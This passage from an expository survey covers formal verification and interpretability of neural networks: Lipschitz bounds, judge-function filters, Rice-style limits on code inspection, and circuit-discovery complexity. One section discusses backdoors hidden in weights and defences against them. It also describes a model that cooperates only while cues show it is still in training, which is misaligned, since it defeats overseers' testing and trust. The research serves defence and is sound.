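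Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, got round this by limiting the size of the activations. They also scaled attention down, removed the layers that normalise activations, and capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. A small model trained on Shakespeare's text predicted 60% of the next pieces correctly with a bound below 2. They then trained models with 145 million weights on text from the internet:

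| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next pieces predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No enforced bound | none | 39.4% |
| Tight limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10^264 | 39.5% |

A bound of 10^264 is useless as a guarantee, because it ensures only that the output moves by at most 1 if the input moves by at most 10^−264, a change far too small for the number formats in which such models usually run. The model may be much more stable than the bound guarantees. Newhouse and colleagues found that its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 pieces of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model, and they suspect that their bound is loose. The experiments therefore show only that this method proves almost no stability at that level of accuracy, and leave open whether accurate language models must be unstable.

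Later work has not closed the gap. *BlockCert* (2025), which tries to certify simplified copies of a transformer's parts, assumes a useful Lipschitz bound for the whole network because it cannot yet prove one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews a form of attention that compares positions by their distance instead of multiplying them. This form has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bound depends on the length of the text. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with guarantees as strong as those for convolutional networks, an older design for images.

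### Building systems from proved parts

All three checks depend on a property that is preserved when parts that have it are combined. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems on this principle in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a general test for alignment, so they recommend that developers not try to verify arbitrary systems and instead start from a finite set of models and operations, where the models provably have the desired property and the operations provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be assembled from such a set, and all of them have the property.

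But some properties can hold for two programs separately and fail when the programs are combined. Suppose one program only ever outputs a recipe for a poison in a secret code, and another decodes any text it receives. Readers can't understand the first program's output, and the second reveals only what people already have in coded form. If the first passes its output to the second, the combined program outputs the recipe in a form anyone can read.

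Melo and colleagues illustrate their proposal mainly with halting. Each layer of a network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. They also assume an algorithm J(i, o), called a judge function, that decides whether the output o is acceptable for the input i. If inputs have a fixed length, one can run the network on all of them and apply J to each output, though they concede this is intractable.

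Their more practical suggestion is a filter that applies J to each output before release and replaces any unacceptable output with a default that J accepts. An inspector then only has to check that every output passes through the filter, not the network's weights. This works for any network that halts and any requirement on single outputs that an algorithm can test. For example, limiting a network's output to numbers between 0 and 1 ensures that one can always read it as a probability.

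The filter is only as good as J, and Melo and colleagues call defining J the main difficulty. J also evaluates only single outputs. When a program runs the model in a loop, as in the AI agents of the previous section, a series of acceptable steps could still add up to something harmful, and the agent might never halt. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

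Melo and colleagues go too far in claiming that guaranteed halting also makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable. The claim is also in the title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). If a program always halts, one can check its output for any single input by running it. But if there are infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether *all* its outputs are acceptable. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program N for n steps, and give an unacceptable output if N has halted by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This program always halts, but its outputs are all acceptable only if N never halts. The question is decidable in Melo and colleagues' example because the input has a fixed length. A fixed limit on the total number of steps would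 have the same effect, as it did for the bus in the previous section. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question can have an unwelcome answer, and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

### From a guaranteed property to a safe system

Suppose a network in the chemical plant from the previous section takes the pressure and temperature in a tank as inputs and sets how far a relief valve opens. It would be dangerous for the valve to close as the pressure rises, and non-negative weights rule this out. But a network whose weights and biases are all 0 passes that check. It also passes the other checks, because its Lipschitz bound is 0 and it always halts, but it keeps the valve shut even when the pressure is high enough to burst the tank.

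For this network, a few tests can establish what the structural check leaves out. Suppose the valve must be fully open whenever the pressure is at least 50 bar, and the temperature sensor never reads below 0 °C. If the signs of the weights show that the network is monotone, engineers need to test only one input, 50 bar and 0 °C. If the valve opens fully there, it also does so whenever the pressure and temperature are at least that high, which neither the signs nor the test could prove alone.

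A Lipschitz bound L can similarly extend test results to untested inputs. Suppose an output must never exceed 1, and tests on a grid of inputs give at most 0.9. If every input is within 0.1/L of a grid point, the output never exceeds 1. With a bound of 9 instead of 1.5, the grid has to be six times finer in each direction, which requires 36 times as many tests for two inputs and about 60 million times as many for ten. Whether the proof is practical can therefore depend on how the network is written, even when the function is the same.

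These proofs are possible because engineers can express what they want from the valve in terms of the network's input and output numbers. Nobody knows how to do this for most of what people want from a language model. There is no obvious way to order requests so that the right response only ever goes up. Stability is not always desirable either, since adding the word "not" to an instruction should change the response completely. Brau and colleagues emphasise that even for image classifiers, a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for all similar images.

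Proofs that start from an explanation of how one particular trained network works, which a later section discusses, also need an exact statement of what to prove. The filter of Melo and colleagues could enforce "no reply helps anyone make a poison" if somebody wrote a judge function for it. People cannot read every reply before a system sends it, so in practice the judge would have to be another trained network. We would then need to know whether that network recognises every dangerous reply, which is again a question about a trained network's behaviour. We could not settle it by knowing that the network halts, or that it is monotone or stable.

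## Whether reading the code reveals more than running it

If a question is about a system's behaviour, reading the code can save an enormous amount of testing, or none at all. A Boolean circuit, for example, is built of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT (and is unrelated to the network circuits of interpretability research). Suppose one has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 for exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Someone with black-box access can only find this combination by trying one after another. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) describes an adversary who answers 0 to every query until the last. No order of queries helps against that, so the search can take about a million queries.

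Suppose a circuit has 20 inputs and accepts exactly one combination of them. Someone who can read the circuit may find that combination without running it. The simplest circuit for this function is a single AND of the 20 inputs, with a NOT in front of some of them. The inputs with a NOT must be 0 and the others must be 1. But the same function also has circuits with thousands of tangled gates, and reading one of those may be no faster than running it on all of the roughly one million combinations, which takes a computer moments. With 100 inputs, trying every combination at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

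### With unlimited time

In computability theory, the question is whether a program gives any information about its function that the function's values do not, regardless of running time. Having the program is never worse than having the values, since we can run it to get them. It might be better, because at any point a tester has seen only finitely many values, which many functions share, while the program determines the whole function from the start.

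For programs that may run forever, reading the code does not let us decide any more extensional properties than running it does. A black-box tester who tries many inputs in parallel sees a growing list of input-output pairs, with pauses of unpredictable length. If the function has no values, the list stays empty. An algorithm that decides a property from such lists must still answer after a finite wait, and the list for any other function could start with a wait just as long. The algorithm therefore gives every function the same answer, which means it can decide only trivial properties. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of algorithms that read the program.

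Some properties are easy to decide, however, for programs that halt on every input. For example, we can find out whether such a program returns 1 for the input 0 by running it. (Rice's own result for always-halting programs concerned the set a program lists, and no finite part of the list determines what else is on it.) Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1957 that if an algorithm can decide an extensional property from the text of any always-halting program, another algorithm can decide it from the program's outputs alone.

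The main step again uses a self-referential program. Suppose D decides the property from a program's text, and the function f has the property. Let e be a program that, on input n, runs D on e's own text for n steps and returns f(n) if D has not answered by then.

- If D never answered, e would compute f and always halt, so D would have to answer after all.
- If D answers no, let e go on returning f(n). Then e computes f, which has the property, so D is wrong.
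- D must therefore answer yes, after some number of steps t. For inputs from t onwards, let e search for a function g that agrees with f on all inputs below t and that D rejects, and let e copy g. (It searches only among functions that are 0 from some point on, which are easy to list.) If e found such a g, D would have accepted e and rejected another program for the same function.

So no such g exists, and a similar argument extends this to every computable function that agrees with f below t. The first t values therefore determine the answer. With a little more work, one can turn this into an algorithm that uses only the function's values.

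Richard Friedberg found in 1958 that reading a program can reveal more than running it if we only want to semi-decide a property. His example concerns functions that return only 0 and 1. In this example, a number n is simple if some program shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits produces a sequence that starts with n zeros followed by a 1. The number 2^1,000,000 is simple because a short program can calculate it, but most numbers of that size are not. A function has Friedberg's property if it always returns 0, or if the first input for which it returns 1 is a simple number.

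Given a program of k bits for the function, an algorithm can confirm the property by reading the first 2^(k+2) values:

- If they are all 0, it accepts. Either the function is always 0, or its first 1 comes at some n of at least 2^(k+2). In that case log₂ n − 1 is greater than k, so the given program is itself short enough to make n simple.
- If there is a 1 among them, the algorithm searches for a short enough program and accepts if it finds one.

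An algorithm that is given only a function's values cannot do this. After reading some finite number of zeros, it would have to accept the function that is always 0. It would also accept every other function that starts with the same zeros, including those whose first 1 comes later at a number that isn't simple.

| | Deciding a property | Semi-deciding a property |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that may run forever | no gain from the program | no gain |
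| Programs that always halt | no gain | some gain |

Friedberg's algorithm uses the program's length and otherwise only runs it. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2018) proves more generally that an algorithm can answer exactly the same questions about a function whether it is given a program for the function or only the function's values and any upper bound on the length of the shortest program that computes it. The bound helps because it leaves only finitely many candidate programs, at least one of which is correct. An algorithm generally cannot tell which one, so a program does contain more information than the values and the bound, but the additional information does not help answer these questions.

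The theorem covers partial and total functions and many other infinite objects, such as real numbers. It applies to deciding, semi-deciding, and weaker tasks in which an algorithm may change its answer a fixed number of times. The equivalence can fail when the answer is itself a sufficiently complicated infinite object instead of a yes or no. Hoyrup and Rojas construct a task of this kind for partial functions in which having the program is strictly better than having the values and the bound, but leave open whether one exists for total functions. The equivalence can also fail for algorithms that can use an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

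For a neural network, the combined size of the weights file and the program that runs it is the kind of upper bound the theorem requires. Suppose a company offers a model only through a website but publishes this size. By the theorem, outsiders with unlimited time could then learn as much about the model's function by querying it as they could from the weights. The time needed is enormous, since Friedberg's algorithm reads 2^1002 values for a program of only 1,000 bits. The theorem also does not cover intensional properties, many of which anyone with the file can read directly from it.

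### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Given enough time, a tester can run the 20-input circuit on every combination of inputs and learn everything about the function it computes. The same is true of any Boolean circuit, so reading one can only help a tester learn about its function faster.

Rice's theorem does not carry over to circuits directly. "Accepts the combination of all zeros" is a non-trivial extensional property, but anyone can check it by running the circuit once. Boaz Barak and colleagues therefore proposed in 2001 to treat a property as trivial if a tester can decide it with few queries. Their conjecture, which they called a scaled-down Rice's theorem, is now known as the Black-Box Hypothesis:

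*If an efficient algorithm can decide an extensional property of Boolean functions by reading a circuit for the function, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it by querying the function, given only the number of inputs and an upper bound on the circuit's size.*

"Efficient" means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. It may make random choices, as long as its probability of error is at most 1/3. The upper bound on the circuit's size plays the same role as the bound on program length in Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem.

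If the Black-Box Hypothesis is true, then P is not equal to NP. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One problem in NP is Circuit-SAT, the problem of determining whether a given circuit accepts any combination of inputs. We can check a proposed combination by running the circuit once. If P were equal to NP, an efficient algorithm could solve Circuit-SAT by reading the circuit. But no efficient algorithm can solve it by queries alone, because a tester may need about 2ⁿ queries for n inputs, and even a quantum computer needs on the order of 2^(n/2). The hypothesis would then be false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which nobody has managed to do.

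Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, give evidence that disproving it may be very hard too. They show that certain kinds of counterexample would make Circuit-SAT much easier than most researchers believe it is. Suppose a fast algorithm could tell from a circuit whether it accepts an odd number of combinations. If we know that a circuit accepts at most one, "odd" means one and "even" means none, so the algorithm solves Circuit-SAT for that circuit. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani's randomised method (1986) extends this to other circuits by turning any circuit C into a short list of circuits. These accept nothing if C accepts nothing, but if C accepts something, then with a probability of at least 1/2, one of them accepts exactly one combination.

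Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this to other properties. They need a function f that has a fairly small circuit and is sensitive, meaning that changing f's output for a single combination often changes whether f has the property. The algorithm for Circuit-SAT then works as follows:

1. Apply Valiant and Vazirani's method to C. Suppose one of the resulting circuits accepts exactly one combination.
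2. Shift that circuit's inputs by a random amount, so that the accepted combination lands in a random place.
3. Build a circuit that computes f but flips the output wherever the shifted circuit accepts.
4. Check whether the new circuit still has the property if f had it, or still lacks it if f did not. If the answer has changed, C accepts something.

If f is sensitive at half of all combinations, the flip lands on one of them half the time, and repeating the procedure makes an error very unlikely. For any property that depends only on how many combinations a function accepts, a suitable f exists. Circuits of polynomial size could then solve Circuit-SAT. If f is sensitive at fewer combinations, but still exponentially many, the conclusion is only that circuits of less than exponential size could solve it. Both results require f to be supplied, and the proof gives no method for finding it.

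They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false only if Circuit-SAT is easy, but this remains unproven, because a property might be hard to decide by queries without having such a function f. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Barak and colleagues found a collection of circuits and a question about them that an efficient algorithm can answer by reading any circuit in the collection, but not by queries. Their result does not refute the hypothesis, because the algorithm only has to be right about circuits in the collection.

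Even a modest general advantage from reading circuits would be a breakthrough. Williams proves that if some algorithm for Circuit-SAT beat trying all 2ⁿ input combinations by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial, then some problems in NEXP, a very large class, would have no circuits of polynomial size. This conclusion is widely believed but was unproven when he wrote. He had just proved a similar result for a restricted type of circuit, guided by the idea that an algorithm that analyses circuits slightly faster than black-box testing allows can be used to prove what those circuits cannot compute.

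### How the type of code matters

For some restricted types of code, reading the code provably reveals more than running it. A read-once branching program is a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box reads one input and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1, and no path reads the same input twice. The program accepts at least one combination of inputs exactly when a path leads from the start to an accepting end, which an algorithm can check quickly by following the arrows. Someone who can only run the program may need to try all 2ⁿ combinations of its n inputs. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that the corresponding version of the Black-Box Hypothesis is therefore false.

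If a formula combines its inputs using only AND and OR and uses each input once, a tester can work out the whole formula by running it on the order of n² times, where n is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that means hundreds of queries instead of the roughly one million needed to try every combination. Reading the formula saves some work, but an efficient tester can still learn everything about its function.

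Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, generalise the hypothesis by varying the type of code and the power of the analyst. They prove several versions outright for weak analysts. One kind of weak analyst is a circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes the text of another circuit as input. Even with almost exponentially many gates, it can decide only extensional properties that are trivial for each number of inputs.

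Their proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem. Circuits with few layers cannot compute parity, that is, whether a string y contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose an analyst could tell some circuit C from circuits that always output 0. For any string y, we can write the circuit

D(x) = C(x) AND parity(y),

with y built in as a constant. If y contains an odd number of 1s, D computes the same function as C, and otherwise it always outputs 0. The analyst could therefore find the parity of y by reading D's text, which contradicts the fact that it cannot compute parity. The result is striking, but these analysts are so weak that they cannot even work out what an arbitrary circuit outputs for a given input. An inspector with a computer can.

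Chapman and Williams also consider more powerful analysts, which are circuits of polynomial size. They prove that for these analysts, the Black-Box Hypothesis for nondeterministic circuits is true exactly when NP contains a problem that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve. A nondeterministic circuit has extra inputs, and it accepts a combination of its ordinary inputs if some setting of the extra ones makes the output 1. Most researchers believe that NP contains such a problem, but a proof would be a major advance.

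Chapman and Williams also note a consequence for formal verification, which is that if the hypothesis fails for a type of program, one can check some property efficiently from the code but not by testing. The structural checks in the previous section, such as the one for non-negative weights, exploit this kind of restriction to a particular type of program.

These hypotheses are about every circuit of a certain type, not about one trained network. If the Black-Box Hypothesis is true, then for any property that efficient testing cannot decide, every efficient method of inspection fails on some circuits. Those might be deliberately scrambled circuits that an inspector never encounters, and the plain circuit with 20 inputs would be no harder to read. If the hypothesis is false, inspection has an advantage for some property, but perhaps not one anyone cares about.

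### Weights prepared by an adversary

Scrambled circuits matter more when someone has a reason to produce them, such as hiding a backdoor, which is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Someone who downloads weights from a stranger may be unable to find a backdoor even by inspecting them thoroughly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier work that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, altered weights can be computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, even for an inspector with full white-box access. No efficient inspection can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor, though some may be easier to find.

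Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender an easier task. The defender does not have to find a trigger in the weights, only to recognise one when it arrives as an input. They define the task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
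4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, along with a full description of the function, and has to say which.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, f might already contain an odd exception at the trigger, and the "altered" function could be the one without it. The defender would then have no way of telling which function was the original.

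With unlimited time, the defender can almost always win if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender runs the function on random inputs, uses the results to predict what f would answer on the suspicious input, and raises the alarm if the actual answer is different.

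Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 random inputs at a time, which miss all the affected inputs at least four times out of five. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote, to make up for the occasional batch that contains an affected input. By the bound in the proof, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games.

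This defence requires only running the function, not reading its description. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no defender, even one who reads the description, can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Reading adds little when computation time is unlimited, as in the theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield.

### Which model classes an efficient defender can protect

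The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, but a faster one exists for some classes of functions. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in it to find, with high probability, a rule that is almost correct. A textbook example is the class of rules that consist of a single AND, such as the plain circuit with 20 inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, by using the learning algorithm to make the predictions.

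Another defence, for small decision trees, does use the code. A decision tree checks the value of one input variable after another, and each value determines which branch to take, until it reaches a leaf with the output. If all combinations of input values are equally likely, the defender only has to count the variables the tree checks for the suspicious input before it reaches a leaf.

To see why, suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in a billion. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the altered one. At least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all these inputs, so 1/2^(a+b) is at most one in a billion, and a + b must be at least 30. Each leaf at depth 15 or more receives at most 1/2¹⁵ of all inputs, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so a random input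 reaches one of them at most about 3% of the time. If a is 14 or less, b is at least 16. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the input reaches a leaf at depth 15 or more is therefore wrong in at most about 3% of games.

This defence takes a single run of the tree, whereas learning the tree from its outputs would take far more runs. A black-box defender who can choose inputs could still learn the tree in polynomial time, so the advantage of reading it is again speed. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses how a function computes its output.

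Such defences are difficult to extend to other kinds of code. Looking for a gate that receives a combination of signals it almost never receives otherwise can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula that differs from a simple one on only a single input, but in which every gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least 1/8 of all inputs, so nothing looks unusual when the backdoor is active. An equivalent version of the formula has a part that is active almost only on the trigger, so a defender might first have to find the right way to rewrite the code.

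Under cryptographic assumptions, any efficient defender for general polynomial-size Boolean circuits does hardly better than guessing against some attackers. Neural networks of arbitrary architecture are no easier to defend, because they can imitate circuits gate by gate. For example, if a and b are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a AND b", and 1 − a computes "NOT a". As of 2024, it was unknown whether some classes between these circuits and the defendable ones could be defended efficiently, such as circuits whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

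### Whether ordinary training hides anything

Nobody chooses a network's weights by hand in ordinary training, so the cryptographic results do not show that developers will find such weights in their own models. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that training would produce the kind of function they use in their negative result. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, meaning that its weights implement something simple in a way that is hard to recognize. No one has proved whether efficient inspection is always possible in that case.

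They study backdoors because of a similar worry about training itself. A model might learn to cooperate only when subtle cues indicate that it is still in training. The fully cooperative model corresponds to f, and an input without the cues corresponds to the trigger. They acknowledge a flaw in the analogy. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker has to make the backdoor work for it. In training, there is no such restriction, and the deviant behaviour results from the architecture and the training data.

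How the deviant behaviour arose affects how well the defences carry over. The learning-based defence works only if a freshly learned copy behaves normally on the trigger. If learning produced the deviant behaviour in the original network, it may do so again in the copy. A mechanistic defence that could recognise the part of a network that detects whether training is over should work however that part arose. But few such defences exist, even for simple kinds of code.

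But a developer knows more than the defender in the game, who sees only the finished function. The developer has the training data and can save the weights at every stage of training. In the negative result, a defender who knew how the attacker had built the function could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training record might help in the same way, but they have not proved that it does. A company that downloads finished weights from elsewhere usually doesn't have that record and has to trust whoever trained them.

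Experiments that compare auditors with and without access to the weights, described in a later section, give some evidence of how tangled ordinary trained networks are. Even a network that nobody has scrambled on purpose can take a lot of work to read, because an inspector has to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour among billions of weights and then check that the explanation is correct.

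## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how hard it is to check

Suppose researchers report that a feature of a language model is active only when the prompt is about explosives. They may have tested 10,000 prompts on other subjects and found no exception, or they may have proved that no exception exists. They could use the same words in both cases, but only a proof covers the prompts that nobody tested.

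### Features and network circuits

A feature is a quantity that a network's activations encode, such as how strongly a text concerns explosives. In the simplest case, it is the activation of a single unit. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in weighted sums of activations. If three units have activations 2, 0 and 1, and a feature weights them by 0.5, 1 and 1, the feature has strength 2.

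To find suitable sums, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers had applied this method to models with billions of weights by mid-2024. The problems it lists include features that are never active, duplicate features, and features that change when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. A claim about a feature found this way is therefore about both networks, and a retrained autoencoder might not contain the feature.

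A circuit is a set of a network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out some task. The parts can be single units or larger blocks, such as attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. To run a circuit by itself, researchers have to replace the activations the rest of the network would have supplied. They use zeros, averages, or activations recorded on another input, and call this patching.

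### Four kinds of claim

Some claims depend on the weights alone. One example is the product of spectral norms that Scaman and Virmaux calculated for AlexNet. Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation without running the network on any images.

A second kind of claim describes activations on sampled inputs. Barez and colleagues report that researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected individual neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. These findings hold for the texts the researchers looked at, but the same neuron might respond to something else in a different kind of text.

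Researchers can also intervene on the network as it processes sampled inputs. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", a language model should continue with a number above 73. The researcher first runs the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973 and records all activations. The researcher then runs the circuit on the original sentence, but supplies the recorded activations through every connection outside the circuit. If the output still favours years after 73, the comparison did not need those other connections, at least for this sentence.

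Universal claims cover every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. For example, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the outputs of circuits in image classifiers stay within a chosen distance of the full network's outputs for every image in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph.

Only a universal claim, one about every input, amounts to a guarantee. If 10,000 randomly drawn prompts contain no exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source, but a user looking for an exception will try prompts from other sources. Interventions provide better evidence of cause and effect than observation does, but they also test only a sample of inputs. Facts about the weights are certain, but a guarantee requires a proof that connects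 them to the network's behaviour on every input. For non-negative weights, a two-line proof showed that the network is monotone everywhere.

The claim about explosives is also about a run property, since it concerns an activation during the forward pass. Networks A and C from an earlier section both compute |x|, but C has a unit that is active only for inputs above 5, and A does not. The claims certified by Hadad and colleagues are intensional too, because another network that computes the same function need not contain a small circuit that does the same job.

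### A finite check with too many cases

For programs in general, the property "never executes the marked line" is not even semi-decidable. A fixed network is easier to check in principle. The language model from an earlier section takes at most 1,000 pieces of text, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Given a precise test for whether a text is about explosives, an algorithm could run the model on every input and look for one that activates the feature but fails the test.

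When the inputs are real numbers, such as the speed of an aircraft, trying all of them is impossible, but a ReLU network still leaves only finitely many cases, because each unit is either active or inactive. Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which returns x itself, and suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when x is at most 1:

- If only the first unit is active, x is positive and the output is x, which is at most 1.
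- If only the second unit is active, x is negative and the output is again x, which is below 0.
- If both are active or both are inactive, x can only be 0, and so is the output.

For a fixed combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula that standard methods for linear inequalities can check quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

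A claim about an internal unit requires the same kind of proof as a claim about the output, because the unit's activation is the output of a smaller network that ends at that unit. We can remove the rest of the network and verify the smaller one. If a feature is a weighted sum of activations, we add an output unit that computes the sum.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a verifier can often avoid checking most of the cases. Their algorithm lets a unit's value temporarily violate the ReLU rule while it searches for an input that breaks the property. It repairs violations one at a time, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when the repairs fail. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. For some of these networks they proved, for example, that the network always reports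 "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single middle layer of 10 to 20 units.

Katz and colleagues also proved that determining whether any input violates a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, even for simple properties. Given a violating input, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once. If no such input exists, there may be no short proof of that, so it can be much harder to demonstrate that a property holds than that it fails.

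### Networks with few inputs, noisy weights or attention

A proof of NP-completeness can use highly contrived networks, but verification can also be hard for simpler ones. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* examines networks with few inputs or few layers. A ReLU network with d inputs and k middle layers of at most n units has on the order of n^(kd) straight pieces, which an algorithm can check one by one. One middle layer of 100 units gives about 10,000 pieces with two inputs and about 10²⁰ with ten. Three such layers with ten inputs give about 10⁶⁰. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true (a common assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time), no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case. When the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-hard even with a single input.

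Some questions do become easier when a network has few input variables. For a network with one middle layer and d input variables, an algorithm can determine whether two different inputs ever give the same output in (d + 1)^d times a polynomial number of steps. With two input variables, the first factor is only 9, however wide the layer is. With a second middle layer, this question is probably no longer tractable in the same sense.

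*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that the difficulty of checking a network need not depend on exact coincidences between weights, which random errors would destroy. The proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a set of clauses of the form "a or b or not c", and the network has one middle layer with four units per clause (plus one that does nothing). The network's largest possible output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once.

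With 300 clauses, the largest output is 100 if all of them can be true together and 90 if at most 270 can. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard in general. The gap between the outputs grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and the combined effect of small errors in the weights grows no faster, so random noise of about 0.0005 per weight almost never closes the gap. An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every original network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all problems in NP, which most researchers think does not exist. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically this hard to verify.

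Noise can even make the problem harder if the verifier does not know the exact weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers weights known only to within a small tolerance. For some networks that are easy to verify when the weights are exact, verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. The result holds however small the tolerance, so it can be this hard to guarantee that a property will survive even small later changes to the weights.

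*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. Whether any text activates a feature when it shouldn't is a question of the same form. The paper's question is undecidable for one general class of transformer encoders. It is decidable for encoders that use fixed-width numbers and position markings that repeat periodically, but answering it may take very long, since the paper places it in NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

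### Finding a circuit

Before anyone can verify a claim about a circuit, an interpretability researcher has to find the circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard this is in ordinary layered networks, which transformers also contain as components. In the paper, a circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are set to 0.

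Checking a proposed circuit on a single known input takes one run. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Trying every selection of units is feasible only for tiny networks, since 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ selections. If the circuit has to agree with the network on *every* input, even checking a proposed circuit is a verification problem of the kind just described. Finding such a circuit is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class that covers questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, …?" Most researchers believe this class is larger than NP.

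| Task | For known inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few units that control the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few units that meet every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
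| Find a sufficient circuit and one unit it cannot lose | polynomial time | open |
| Find units active on one list of inputs and not on another | polynomial time | open |

#P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. The hard tasks are still hard when the network is shallow, and for the smallest sufficient circuit, even getting reliably close to the minimum size is intractable. People can at least translate an NP-complete problem into logical satisfiability and use the good solvers available, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that this does not work for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete version.

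A sufficient circuit with one unit it cannot lose, called a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy to find. Suppose we remove a million units one after another, in any order. The network gives the right output with none removed and, we assume, the wrong output with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more unit must break the behaviour. We can find such a point in about 20 tests by testing the halfway point, then the halfway point of the half that must contain a break, and so on. However, all the other units in the resulting circuit may be superfluous.

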